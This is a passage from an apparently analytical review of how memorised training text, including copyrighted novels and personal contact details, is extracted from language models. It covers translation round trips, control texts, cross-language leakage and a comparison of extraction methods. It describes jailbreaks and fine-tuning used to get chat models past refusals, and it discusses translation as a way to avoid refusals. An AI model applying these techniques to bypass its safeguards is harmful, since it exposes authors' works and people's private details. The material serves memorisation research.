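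The number of attempts also needs a realistic limit. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the book's text with those it gave to a later book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. If a memorised passage is improbable enough to begin with, a round trip could make it a thousand times more probable and still be unlikely to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

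#### Control texts

Control texts should resemble the test passages in genre, length and difficulty, but date from after the model's training. The researcher puts them through the same round trips and scores them the same way.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. Each passage gets a score, which for a round trip could be the share of attempts that return the exact text. If there are N controls, the p-value for a test passage is

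p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 99 controls, a passage that beats them all has a p-value of 1/100. If three controls equal or beat it, the p-value is 4/100. With only 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, however close the match. The test limits the rate of false claims for each passage, so a researcher who checks 200 passages that the model never saw should still expect about two false claims at the 1% level.

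The test also guards against copying, since a model that copies will return the controls as often as the test passages.

Good controls can be hard to find. For *The Hunger Games*, Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series, as the control. It quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which a model could easily have memorised, so they had to remove those quotations. They also point out that there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A researcher could compare the existing stories with new mysteries by other authors, but differences in style would weaken the conclusion.

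#### An independent translator

If the chat model produces the foreign version itself, it may already be drawing on memory. For example, it could recite a published French translation, or keep the English sentence structure so closely that translating back into English becomes easy. Using a separate system for the first translation removes this influence, since the chat model then starts from a text it did not write.

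Srivastava and colleagues did this with Microsoft Translator, after searching Google, Amazon Books, Open Library and Goodreads for existing translations. The languages they chose made a memorised translation unlikely, but translations into such languages are also less accurate. An error in the foreign text can remove the cue that would have made the model recall the original. A test could therefore include both a widely used language and one with no published translation of the book.

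The separate system can also translate the foreign text back into English as another baseline. If it returns the same words as the chat model, the passage was probably easy to translate. If the chat model restores unusual words that the separate system misses, memory becomes a more likely explanation, although the chat model may simply be the better translator. The control texts can help distinguish these possibilities.

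When the outward translation comes from an independent source, the chat model is never asked to translate the English, so the test measures only the return leg. Testing whether round trips avoid refusals also requires running the complete procedure on the chat model.

#### Web search and other sources

A chat product that can search the web might find the passage and copy it, which would produce exact matches even if the model had memorised none of it. This would affect recent books as well as old ones. Researchers should turn off search and memory of earlier conversations, upload no files, and record the model version and date. A developer interface with no tools attached is usually easier to control than a consumer app.

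#### Exact and near-verbatim scoring

Exact scoring can greatly understate memorisation because it rejects text with small differences in punctuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* in which Llama 2 70B had a less than 0.1% chance of producing the exact continuation, but a 41% chance of producing it with at most five token edits. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes memorised code that a model reproduced with the variable names translated from English into French, which an exact-match check would also miss.

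However, looser scoring also admits more chance matches, and on a round trip the increase can be very large. For the translator who chooses the original token 80% of the time, allowing up to five wrong tokens out of 50 raises the chance of a match more than 3,000-fold, from 0.0014% to 4.8%. A tolerance that works when a model continues a text from a prefix may therefore be far too generous when the model is translating.

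Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the tolerance in advance, applying it to the controls and using longer passages. If the tolerance is still one in ten but the passage is 200 tokens long, so that 20 tokens may be wrong, the same translator has only about a 0.01% chance of a match.

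## Experiments on open models: does memorised English text survive a change of language?

Base models do not decline requests, so they allow a more direct test of whether a foreign-language text can make a model reproduce what it memorised in English. Researchers have found that it can for phone numbers and email addresses, but nobody appears to have measured whether it can for exact English prose.

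### Contact details recovered from translated web pages

Nazare and colleagues took their test passages from Pile-CC, a collection of English web pages within a public training dataset called the Pile. Each passage led up to one of 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses or 3,000 phone numbers. The team gave each model the 200 tokens before the contact detail, used greedy decoding, and counted a leak only if the model produced the detail exactly.

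They then used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate every prefix into French, Italian, Spanish and German, keeping the meaning and structure as close as possible to the English, and repeated the test. Each translated prefix stops where the English one did, so the model being tested still has to supply the contact detail.

The research group EleutherAI trained three of the seven models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J 6B, on the Pile. Their training data was mostly English and certainly included these pages. The other four, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were trained on many languages, but their developers have not confirmed that the training data included Pile-CC. The table gives the number of leaks from English prefixes, the number from French prefixes, and the second as a percentage of the first.

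| Model | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 340 → 255 (75%) | 167 → 78 (47%) | 161 → 32 (20%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 548 → 492 (90%) | 329 → 195 (59%) | 388 → 111 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 468 → 395 (84%) | 242 → 136 (56%) | 197 → 35 (18%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 591 → 479 (81%) | 328 → 210 (64%) | 285 → 54 (19%) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 505 → 228 (45%) | 267 → 42 (16%) | 138 → 3 (2%) |
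| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 694 → 236 (34%) | 442 → 70 (16%) | 256 → 4 (2%) |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,020 → 426 (42%) | 726 → 121 (17%) | 495 → 18 (4%) |

Results for Italian and Spanish were similar to those for French. German prefixes produced fewer Twitter handles and far fewer phone numbers.

Each of these percentages, labelled "Rel.", is the number of leaks in the other language divided by the number in English, although Nazare and colleagues describe it as the share of English leaks that also occurred in the other language. Llama 3.2 3B's 492 French leaks could include handles that it did not produce from English, so the number it leaked in both languages may be well below 492.

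A model with a higher percentage can also leak less from French. Qwen2.5 3B leaked 395 handles from French prefixes and GPT-J leaked 426, although GPT-J's percentage was half as high. Phone numbers give better evidence that multilingual training helps. GPT-J recovered more of them from English than any other model, but all four multilingual models recovered more than GPT-J from French.

Leakage also depended on the type of contact detail. Given English prefixes, GPT-J leaked 16.5% of the phone numbers, 15.5% of the email addresses and 11.3% of the handles. Given French prefixes, it leaked 0.6%, 2.6% and 4.7%, which reversed the order. Of the three types, phone numbers had the largest share leaked in English for five of the seven models and the smallest in French for all seven. A handle often resembles a name elsewhere on the page, which a translator leaves unchanged, whereas most phone numbers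 have no such link to the text. Nazare and colleagues report that models leaked handles at the highest rate and phone numbers at the lowest, even in English, but their dataset contains three times as many handles as phone numbers.

The team's web search found no copies of the translated prefixes they checked. The closest match scored 47 out of 100 for similarity, below the threshold of 90, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the translated passages. The search does not rule out a separate French page with the same phone number or handle surrounded by different text, which a multilingual model could have learned from directly.

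### Translation compared with rewording

Nazare and colleagues also had open models paraphrase the prefixes, in English and in the four other languages, to separate the effect of language from that of wording. The paraphrases kept the general meaning but changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the order in which people and organisations appeared.

English paraphrases reduced leaks of handles and email addresses to about a quarter or a third of the original number on average, and leaks of phone numbers to about a tenth. Paraphrases in another language reduced leaks of handles and email addresses to about a tenth. The team concluded that a close translation recovers substantially more than a paraphrase, even one in English.

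Their counts support this for the multilingual models. Qwen2.5 7B leaked 328 email addresses from the original English, 210 from the French translation and 123 from the English paraphrase. GPT-J showed the opposite pattern, leaking 121 from the French translation and 226 from the English paraphrase. Both GPT-Neo models also leaked fewer email addresses from the translation than from the paraphrase, and the same was true of phone numbers for all three GPT models. So for the models that certainly trained on these pages, changing the language usually reduced leakage more than changing the wording. Among these models' results, only those for Twitter handles fit the team's conclusion, apart from a tie between the German translation and the English paraphrase for GPT-Neo 1.3B and a reversal in German for GPT-Neo 2.7B.

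The paraphrases also varied in how well they preserved the meaning of their sources. A separate model scored this out of 100, and for passages with Twitter handles the averages ranged from 47 in Italian to 92 in German. Qwen2.5 7B leaked 20 handles from the Italian paraphrases and 135 from the French ones, which averaged 75. Lost meaning could explain part of that gap, but it doesn't explain all of the variation between languages, because the German paraphrases scored highest and produced only 43 leaks.

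Reordering a passage can also change how the prefix ends. The original prefix stops just before the contact detail, often after words such as "email us at". If a paraphrase moves those words to the middle, the model may continue with something else even though it memorised the address. Some of the fall in leaks may therefore be due to an ending that no longer leads into the address, rather than to a weaker memory cue.

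### Contact details that a model can guess

A model can sometimes infer an email address that wasn't in its training data. If a page is about Jane Smith, "janesmith" followed by a common domain is a reasonable guess in any language. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues matter in 32 languages, using three versions of mGPT, a family of multilingual models with public training data.

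For each contact detail s and prompt p, they removed punctuation and found the longest string of characters that the two shared. Their overlap score is the length of that string as a fraction of the detail:

c(s, p) = length of longest shared string / length of s

A score of 1 means the whole detail is already in the prompt. For email addresses, they scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately and averaged the two scores, weighted by length.

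The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, recovered about 1% of the email addresses when given the 100 tokens before them. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the recovered numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the team looked only at prompts with low overlap, it found almost no leaks.

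They also tested about 16,800 examples whose email addresses did not appear in the training data. The success rate rose with the overlap between prompt and address almost as it did for training examples, so a correct address was weak evidence of memorisation when the prompt already contained most of it.

This is a serious objection to counting every cross-language leak as memorised text. Names, web addresses and fax numbers usually pass through translation unchanged, and Nazare and colleagues do not report a comparison with contact details from outside the training data. Guessing could also help explain why handles survived translation so much better than phone numbers.

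But guessing probably does not explain most of the leaks. The models were instructed to keep names, dates and web addresses word for word when paraphrasing, so most of the clues should have remained. Leaks still fell by more than half for every model and every type of contact detail. The two teams' models also differ greatly. GPT-J recovered more than 15% of its email addresses from English, while the largest mGPT recovered about 1%. If a model memorised little, guesses would make up a larger share of its few successes.

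Applying the overlap score to the translated prefixes would help answer this question. The strongest evidence would be phone numbers whose digits appear nowhere in the prompt.

### Similar internal states across languages

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Nazare and colleagues compared the hidden state at the end of each English prefix with the state at the end of its translation. They used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

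similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity of about 0. The team tested only the four multilingual models. For Twitter handles, Qwen2.5 7B had an average similarity of 0.67 between the English prefixes and their French, Italian and Spanish translations. The average was 0.49 for English paraphrases and 0.38 for paraphrases in other languages. Similarity was highest in the middle layers, where the team believe a "cross-lingual bridge" connects different versions of the same memorised content. They suggest this bridge might also explain why deleting a fact in one language can leave it recoverable in another.

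Higher similarity did not reliably mean more leakage. Llama 3.2 3B kept a larger share of its handles in French than Qwen2.5 7B did, but its average similarity for translations was only about 0.38.

German phone numbers were an exception to the general pattern. In Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity between English prefixes and their German translations was 0.37, compared with 0.70 for the other three languages and 0.62 for English paraphrases. The model wrote a phone number after only 468 of the German prefixes, compared with 2,443 of the French ones. The numbers it wrote were correct about equally often, 2.1% of the time in German and 2.2% in French.

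The German prefixes may therefore have failed mainly because the model gave a phone number low probability as the next text. Word order may explain this. "Call us at" becomes "rufen Sie uns unter … an", with the number in the middle, so a translated prefix may end where no number belongs.

The state at the last token helps the model predict what comes next, so two unrelated passages that both end with "phone:" might also have similar states. Without comparing such passages, it is hard to say how much of the measured similarity comes from a specific memory.

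#### Shared meaning in other experiments

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that models' hidden states were more alike for translations of the same sentence than for unrelated sentences, with the largest difference in the middle layers. Without the comparison to unrelated sentences, a peak in similarity in the middle layers would be weak evidence of shared meaning, because *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that similarity followed the same pattern across layers for Finnish sentences paired with random English ones as for true translations.

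Models can even develop matching representations without learning both languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took models trained separately on single languages and rotated one model's representations to align with another's. In the best layer, the nearest English–French match was then correct 98% of the time. Neither model had learned to connect the two languages, so the match must come from similarities in how people use them. This similarity can help a model identify what a French passage is about, but it does not provide the English words a particular author chose.

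Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causes the output, which similarity cannot show. The method copies a state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses it with single words, such as "mill" and the French "moulin", to study whether a model represents a concept separately from the language. *Translation Heads* (2026) applies it to sentence translation to try to separate the parts of a model that handle meaning from those that handle the output language.

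As a control, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) replaces the state at the end of a prompt with the state from either a matching prompt or a different sentence. If both replacements have the same effect, the effect cannot depend on the content of the particular sentence.

The same control would suit memorised text. A researcher could run a model on a French prefix and insert the state from the matching English prefix, then repeat the test with the state from a different English prefix that also precedes a phone number. If only the matching state makes the model write the right number, that state carries information about that particular memory. Nazare and colleagues propose patching as a next step because their evidence is only correlational.

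### Recognising a novel and recalling a name from it

Literary text is closer to what people might try to extract with a round trip. The OWL dataset of Srivastava and colleagues contains passages from the English originals of the 20 novels and from their published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, along with the new machine translations into six languages. The team gave open and commercial models three tasks: naming the book and its author, filling in a hidden character name, and continuing the passage. GPT-4o, a commercial model, did best. Its accuracy on the first two tasks was as follows.

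| Version of the passage | Book and author | Hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translation | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translation | 69.4% | 6.3% |

With the new translations, GPT-4o kept three quarters of its English accuracy at recognising books but only a sixth of its English accuracy at recalling names. Recalling names is closer to extraction because the model has to produce a detail missing from the prompt. GPT-4o's 6.3% accuracy on that task is still probably above chance, because the models averaged 1.5% on English passages from books published in 2024.

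Accuracy in the recognition task depended largely on character names. Across all the models, average accuracy on new translations fell from 36.5% to 6.7% when the researchers hid the character's name. Shuffling the words of a passage lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points. A model can therefore often identify *Alice in Wonderland* from the name "Alice" and a few typical words, without relying on word order. To reproduce a passage exactly, it would also have to locate the passage within the book.

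The team describe their results as a lower bound, because errors in the machine translations may have made both tasks harder.

The open models did less well than GPT-4o but also recognised books across languages. OLMo, whose developers reportedly trained it only on English, named the book and author for more than 22% of passages in five of the six new languages. At least some of this ability therefore does not require much training in the other language. Recalling details was much harder. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo filled in only 0.1% of the hidden names in Maithili, the sixth language.

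Of the three tasks, continuation is the closest to reproducing prose, but the model was prompted to continue in the language of the passage. Even a perfect continuation of a Spanish passage would reproduce the published Spanish translation, not the English novel.

### How memorisation varies between languages

When a model translates out of English, how often it recites a published translation may depend on the target language. In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation in 95 languages. They sampled up to 50,000 training passages per language, gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 15 tokens exactly. The 13-billion-parameter mGPT did so 1.6% of the time with the longest prompts, compared with about 0.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

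Earlier work had mostly assumed that memorisation depends on the amount of training data. The team set out to challenge this assumption, and found no clear relationship when they compared all the languages at once. They then compared only languages that a model represents in similar ways. For each such pair i and j, let m be the memorisation rate and t the number of training tokens. Their measure is

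ρ = Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ) / √[Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)² × Σ(tᵢ − tⱼ)²]

A value near −1 means that, within a pair, the language with less data tends to have more memorisation. When the team measured memorisation by the probability a model gave to the true continuation, ρ was −0.63 for the smaller mGPT and −0.78 for the larger one. With exact matches, which matter most for extraction, it was −0.49 for the smaller model and −0.13 for the larger one. For mGPT, the evidence that languages with less data are memorised more is weakest for exact matches in the larger model. Results for mT5, another family of models, were inconsistent.

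Nazare and colleagues cite this study as a sign that memorised content spreads between languages through shared representations. The study did not test that directly, because every prompt was in the same language as its continuation. Two related languages could have similar memorisation rates without a prompt in one producing text from the other.

The effect of a language is also difficult to separate from the effects of the model and the text. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned four small models, one per language, on translated medical sentences. With prompts of only five words, the Italian model produced more than 8,000 distinct training passages, the Spanish model more than 6,000, the French model about 1,200 and the English model fewer than 1,000.

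They attribute the high Italian figure partly to redundancy, meaning how well neighbouring words predict each other. Redundancy was highest in the Italian text, but it was lower in the Spanish text than in the English, even though the Spanish model leaked over six times as much as the English one from short prompts. The four models also had different developers and earlier training data, so the differences may not come from language at all.

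In *Memorization is Language-Sensitive*, Satvaty, Visman and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from the same Pythia models and using the same texts in English, Dutch, Slovenian, Polish and Czech. After fine-tuning on medical documents, the largest model, with one billion parameters, completed 27% of the English passages exactly, compared with 18% to 23% in the other languages. They suggest that the model memorised new English text more easily because it was already best at English.

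The order reversed for speeches from the European Parliament, which were in Pythia's original training data. The model exactly completed none of the English passages, but up to 0.14% of those in the other languages. The researchers gave longer prompts in languages that need more tokens, but required 16 tokens of output in every language. Sixteen Polish tokens cover about as much text as seven English ones, so the Polish test was easier to pass.

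Translated copies in the training data might also strengthen memorisation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a test of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, in which its developers gave it the first half of texts from the last part of its training data. The model seldom reproduced the rest word for word. One of the exceptions with moderate overlap was a long Estonian medical text. The training data contained translations of this text, but also five copies in Estonian data and parallel texts, so the repeated Estonian wording alone could explain the result.

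### From contact details to exact prose

A round trip requires the model to choose between English wordings, but recalling a phone number does not, because the number looks the same in French and English. The experiments with contact details also had the model continue a foreign text in the same language, whereas the return leg of a round trip gives it the complete foreign passage and an instruction to write English. That instruction could help by restoring the language in which the model memorised the text, or it could hinder by making the model translate each phrase closely instead of reciting.

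GPT-J would suit a first test of prose, because its training data is public and it demonstrably memorised some of these web pages. A researcher could choose English passages that GPT-J completes exactly from a 50-token prefix, have another system translate them into French, and show GPT-J a few unrelated translations as examples before asking it to translate the passages back. The Parliament speeches would be a poor choice with Pythia, because the tested models did not complete any of the English passages.

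A more gradual version would supply the French passage and the first few words of the English original, and record how many English words the model needs before it produces the rest exactly. The researcher would repeat this once without any French and once with the French translation of an unrelated passage. If the model needs fewer English words with the right French text than in the other two conditions, that text is helping it produce the passage. Control texts written after GPT-J was trained would show how much of that help comes from ordinary translation.

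## How round trips compare with other extraction methods on aligned chat models

Researchers have published at least seven other methods for extracting memorised text from chat models and measured how much text each one returns. Nobody appears to have measured this for round trips that start and end in English. A comparison can still show what the user needs for each method, how strict its test for a match is, and which results a round trip would have to beat.

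Three of the methods collect any memorised text the model happens to produce. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues obtained their 10,000 passages from GPT-3.5 by giving it a repetitive task until it dropped its chat style and wrote text resembling web pages. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried the same on Gemini 1.5 Pro in a follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, training the finished models further on their own examples so that they would continue text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) searched for inputs that make open models as uncertain as possible about the next token.

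With the other four methods, the user chooses which text to try to extract. Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*, asked for news articles in small pieces. Ahmed and colleagues gave chat models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, had a second model criticise each attempt so that the first could try again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full text.

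| Method | What the user must hold | Access | Chosen text? | Test for a match | Cost or effort | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive task | Nothing from the text | Ordinary queries | No | 50 exact tokens, found in 9 terabytes of web text | $200 (GPT-3.5); $113 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 27,171 passages (GPT-3.5); 23 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Fine-tuning to continue text | 1,000 example texts, plus the opening of any chosen text | Fine-tuning service | Yes | 50 exact tokens | $3 (GPT-3.5); $30 (GPT-4) | Training text in 23.7% of outputs (GPT-3.5) and 20.5% (GPT-4) |
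| Confusion-inducing inputs | Nothing from the text | The model's weights | No | 50 tokens, in some cases with a few mismatches | 500 inputs per model | Up to 18.8% of outputs (Llama 3 70B Instruct) and 10.6% (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) |
| One sentence at a time | A summary, plus the sentence before each one requested | Ordinary queries | Yes | One exact sentence of at least eight words | About 30 requests per article in the first round | At least one sentence from 73 of 3,723 articles (two unnamed models, 2024) |
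| Continuing from the opening | The first sentence or two | Ordinary queries | Yes | Near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words | $1.37 to $119.97 for one novel | 4.0% (GPT-4.1) to 95.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of that novel |
| Feedback loop | The whole text | Ordinary queries | Yes | Words shared in the same order | Up to five rounds per passage | Average score of 0.46 out of 1 on copyrighted books (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7) |
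| Fine-tuning on plot summaries | Other books, plus detailed summaries of the chosen one | Fine-tuning service | Yes | Runs of at least five words; longest exact run | 100 outputs per excerpt; price not reported | Up to 85–90% of a book in five-word runs; longest exact run over 460 words (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1) |
| Translation round trip | The title, part of the text or all of it | Ordinary queries | Yes, in principle | No agreed test | Not measured | Not measured for English |

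### What the user must already have

For someone who wants to extract a book they do not own, the most useful method is the one that requires the least of the book's text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested 13 books, two of them in the public domain, by giving the model only the first sentence or two and then repeatedly asking it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the two models that refused a direct request, complied only after the team used a known jailbreak.

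Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8%, Grok 3 returned 70.3% and GPT-4.1 returned 4.0%. The longest single passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

These were exceptions, since most runs returned 10% of a book or less. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for the novel *The Duchess War* and for the control, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the models' training cutoffs.

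The other chosen-text methods need much more of the text. Su and colleagues described an article so that the model could identify it, then supplied one sentence at a time and asked for the next. In their last and most intensive round, they supplied all the earlier sentences, so using this method on a whole article requires already having the article.

In Duarte and colleagues' feedback loop, a second model compares each attempt with the original and describes what is missing or wrong without quoting it, so the user must have the complete text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, GPT-4o wrote the plot summaries from the books themselves, and the summaries were about half as long as the excerpts they described.

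These three methods are better suited to showing that a model memorised a text than to obtaining the text. An author who suspects that a model memorised their novel already has the text that the methods require.

A round trip can serve either purpose, depending on its form. The title-only form needs even less input than Ahmed and colleagues supplied. The full-text form gives the user nothing new and is weaker evidence than the feedback loop, because the original wording is already in the conversation. Someone who owns the French edition of an English novel, but not the original, could also supply the French and ask for English, a use that none of the other seven methods was designed for.

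### Collecting any memorised text

Methods that cannot target a chosen text can be very cheap. Nasr and colleagues (2025) extracted 27,171 distinct passages from GPT-3.5 for $200 in queries, or less than a cent each. The passages included contact details, computer code and complete poems, and the longest was a website's terms of service, at more than 4,000 characters. Over 93% appeared only once, so a user looking for a particular passage might never see it.

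The repetitive task was far less productive on other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro abandoned the task in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but the experiment returned only 23 passages for $113, or nearly $5 each. The task did not work on GPT-4, and a patch later stopped it from working on ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning increased the amount of memorised text extracted from both OpenAI models. The team trained each model on 1,000 examples, prompted it with 1,000 random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and searched the outputs for training text that was not among the examples. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 1.0% of GPT-4's contained a match of at least 50 tokens. These figures rose to 10.2% and 11.5% after fine-tuning on ordinary documents from the Pile, and to 23.7% and 20.5% when the examples were memorised passages already extracted with the repetitive task. The prices of $3 and $30 do not include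 the cost of obtaining those passages.

Even fine-tuning does not extract all the memorised text. It raised the share of outputs containing training text from zero to 3.7% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, but the base model reached 9.6% without any fine-tuning.

Ko and colleagues started from an observation about when memorised text appears. They measured a model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy,

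H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

where p(u) is the probability of each possible token u. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and one bit when two tokens are equally likely. In Llama 2 70B, a run of high-entropy tokens came before the memorised text that emerged from repetitive tasks. The team therefore used the model's weights to search for short inputs with the highest possible average entropy.

One extraction method for aligned models adds a round of fine-tuning on questions paired with wrong answers. After this round, Llama 3 70B Instruct produced training text in up to 18.8% of outputs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier fine-tuning method when neither method had access to training data. In these tests, the models received inputs without the chat format, so the result does not show what a user of a chat product could obtain.

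If a round trip works, it probably works in almost the opposite way, because the foreign text reduces the model's uncertainty.

### Separating refusals from recall

A method can return more text because the model refuses less often or because it reproduces more when it complies. Duarte and colleagues measured the two effects separately by adding one component at a time. They tested four chat models on 15 copyrighted books and scored the outputs' overlap with the original from 0 to 1.

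Asking the model to continue a prefix scored 0.088 on average. Describing the passage instead raised the score to 0.258. Adding a step to overcome refusals raised it to 0.366, and adding the feedback loop raised it to 0.460, so these last two steps added about 0.1 each.

The gain in exact text can be much larger than these averages suggest. With Claude 3.7, the full method extracted about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from the first Harry Potter novel, while the best of the simpler methods extracted 75. In tests on DeepSeek V3, almost half of the passages did not improve with feedback, and most of the others made nearly all their gains in the first round.

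A similar sequence of requests could be used to test a round trip. The first could be for a passage in English, the second for the same passage in French only, and the third for the French followed by the English. If the model refuses the first request but accepts the second, translation avoids the refusal. The third would show whether the round trip preserves the exact words.

### What counts as a match

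The tests in the table differ greatly in strictness. Ahmed and colleagues required passages of at least 100 words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, which they estimate to be about 38 words. Su and colleagues accepted a single sentence of eight words, and the coverage score in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counts runs of five words.

The paper reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this figure is invalid. Cooper, who also worked with Ahmed on the book experiments, accepts that the longest runs, of hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

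Cooper's main objection is that five-word runs are often ordinary phrases. The team also generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, or about 100 times the book's length in total, and counted a word as covered if it was part of a match in any output. Even an unlikely phrase therefore had many chances to match. If a phrase occurs six times in the book, a single match covers all six.

The summaries may also give away some of the wording. The team removed five-word overlaps between the summary and the output, but a summary that keeps the order of events and many key words can still guide a model towards the original phrasing. Cooper notes that the paper doesn't test books the models could not have seen, and that such a test would show how much coverage comes from these sources.

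Two of the paper's results suggest that chance and leaked wording don't explain everything. GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% coverage before fine-tuning, with no exact run longer than 26 words. Fine-tuning on synthetic text produced almost no extraction, while fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as on copyrighted books. But a model trained on novels may write more like a novelist and so match more short phrases without having memorised them. The exact runs of more than 460 words, about 12 times the usual minimum, are much stronger evidence of memorisation.

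Cooper's objection would apply even more strongly to a round trip, since a full translation gives away more than a summary does.

The score that Duarte and colleagues used, ROUGE-L, has a similar weakness. In its usual form it is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. The words don't have to be next to each other. Fitzgerald's closing sentence has 14 words. The paraphrase "And so we row on, boats against the stream, carried endlessly back into the past" has 15, and the two share a sequence of ten. The score is 20/29, or 0.69, although no exact run is longer than four words. That is higher than the feedback loop's average of 0.62 on public-domain books.

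Duarte and colleagues also counted 40-token passages with at most five wrong tokens. This test worked well for their method, which found at most one such passage per model in each of five books published after the models' training. It would work badly for a round trip, because the translator from the earlier example, who picks the original token 80% of the time, would pass it on about 16% of passages.

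The news-article study shows why a looser test needs controls. In the first round, one of the two models produced a near match, with up to 10% of the words wrong, for at least one sentence in 20% of the older New York Times articles. It did the same for 17% of articles published after its training, which it could not have memorised. Most of the near matches are therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

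Exact matches separated the two groups better, but there were few of them. The same model produced an exact sentence in the right position for 18 of 3,723 older articles and none of 900 newer ones. If the true rate were the same for both groups, all 18 would fall among the older articles only about 2% of the time. The other model did so for eight older articles and one newer one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 45% of the time.

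### Why the yields do not form a ranking

Two of the studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, with opposite rankings. Ahmed and colleagues extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. On public-domain books, the feedback loop scored 0.255 with Gemini, the lowest of the four models, and 0.652 with GPT-4.1. The studies used different books, requests, settings and scores, and any of these could explain the reversal.

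Ahmed and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the settings alone made a large difference to how much text they recovered. They chose the best settings for each model separately and mostly reported one run per book. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but returned more text when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter. They warn against concluding that one company's model memorises more than another's or resists extraction better.

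The choice of texts matters at least as much. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had already memorised heavily, while Su and colleagues took thousands of articles from broad sections of a newspaper. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments of Nasr and colleagues, GPT-3.5 continued about 4% of book excerpts exactly for 50 tokens. With the same method, the figure was above 75% for passages the team already knew the model had memorised.

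Percentages can also mislead when books differ in length. GPT-4.1 returned 4.0% of the Harry Potter novel, or about 3,200 words. Grok 3 returned 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. Other studies report the share of outputs that contain training text, which cannot be converted into a share of a book.

Cooper and colleagues describe an extraction method as a combination of the model, the way it picks tokens, the prompts, the score, and the rule for accepting a match. The rows of the table differ in most of these at once. Besides the comparison with unseen texts, the team proposes calling a text extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. All the yields in the table predate that proposal.

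Even with everything else equal, a single total for each method would not show whether two methods extract the same text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues compared two methods on the base model GPT-J, using 16,647 training sequences. One method prompted the model with the true prefix of each sequence, and the other sampled several hundred billion tokens from random prompts.

The prefix method recovered 5,010 of the sequences and random prompting recovered 2,417, but only 1,799 were recovered by both. Random prompting therefore found 618 sequences that the prefix method missed. A round trip could also be useful, even if it recovered few passages in total, as long as some of them were passages that direct requests do not return.

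The results also go out of date. The newest chat models in these studies came out in 2025, and no published test appears to cover the models companies offer at the end of 2026. Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their method in September 2025 and found three months later that it still worked on some of the systems.

### Ordinary requests return much less than prefixes

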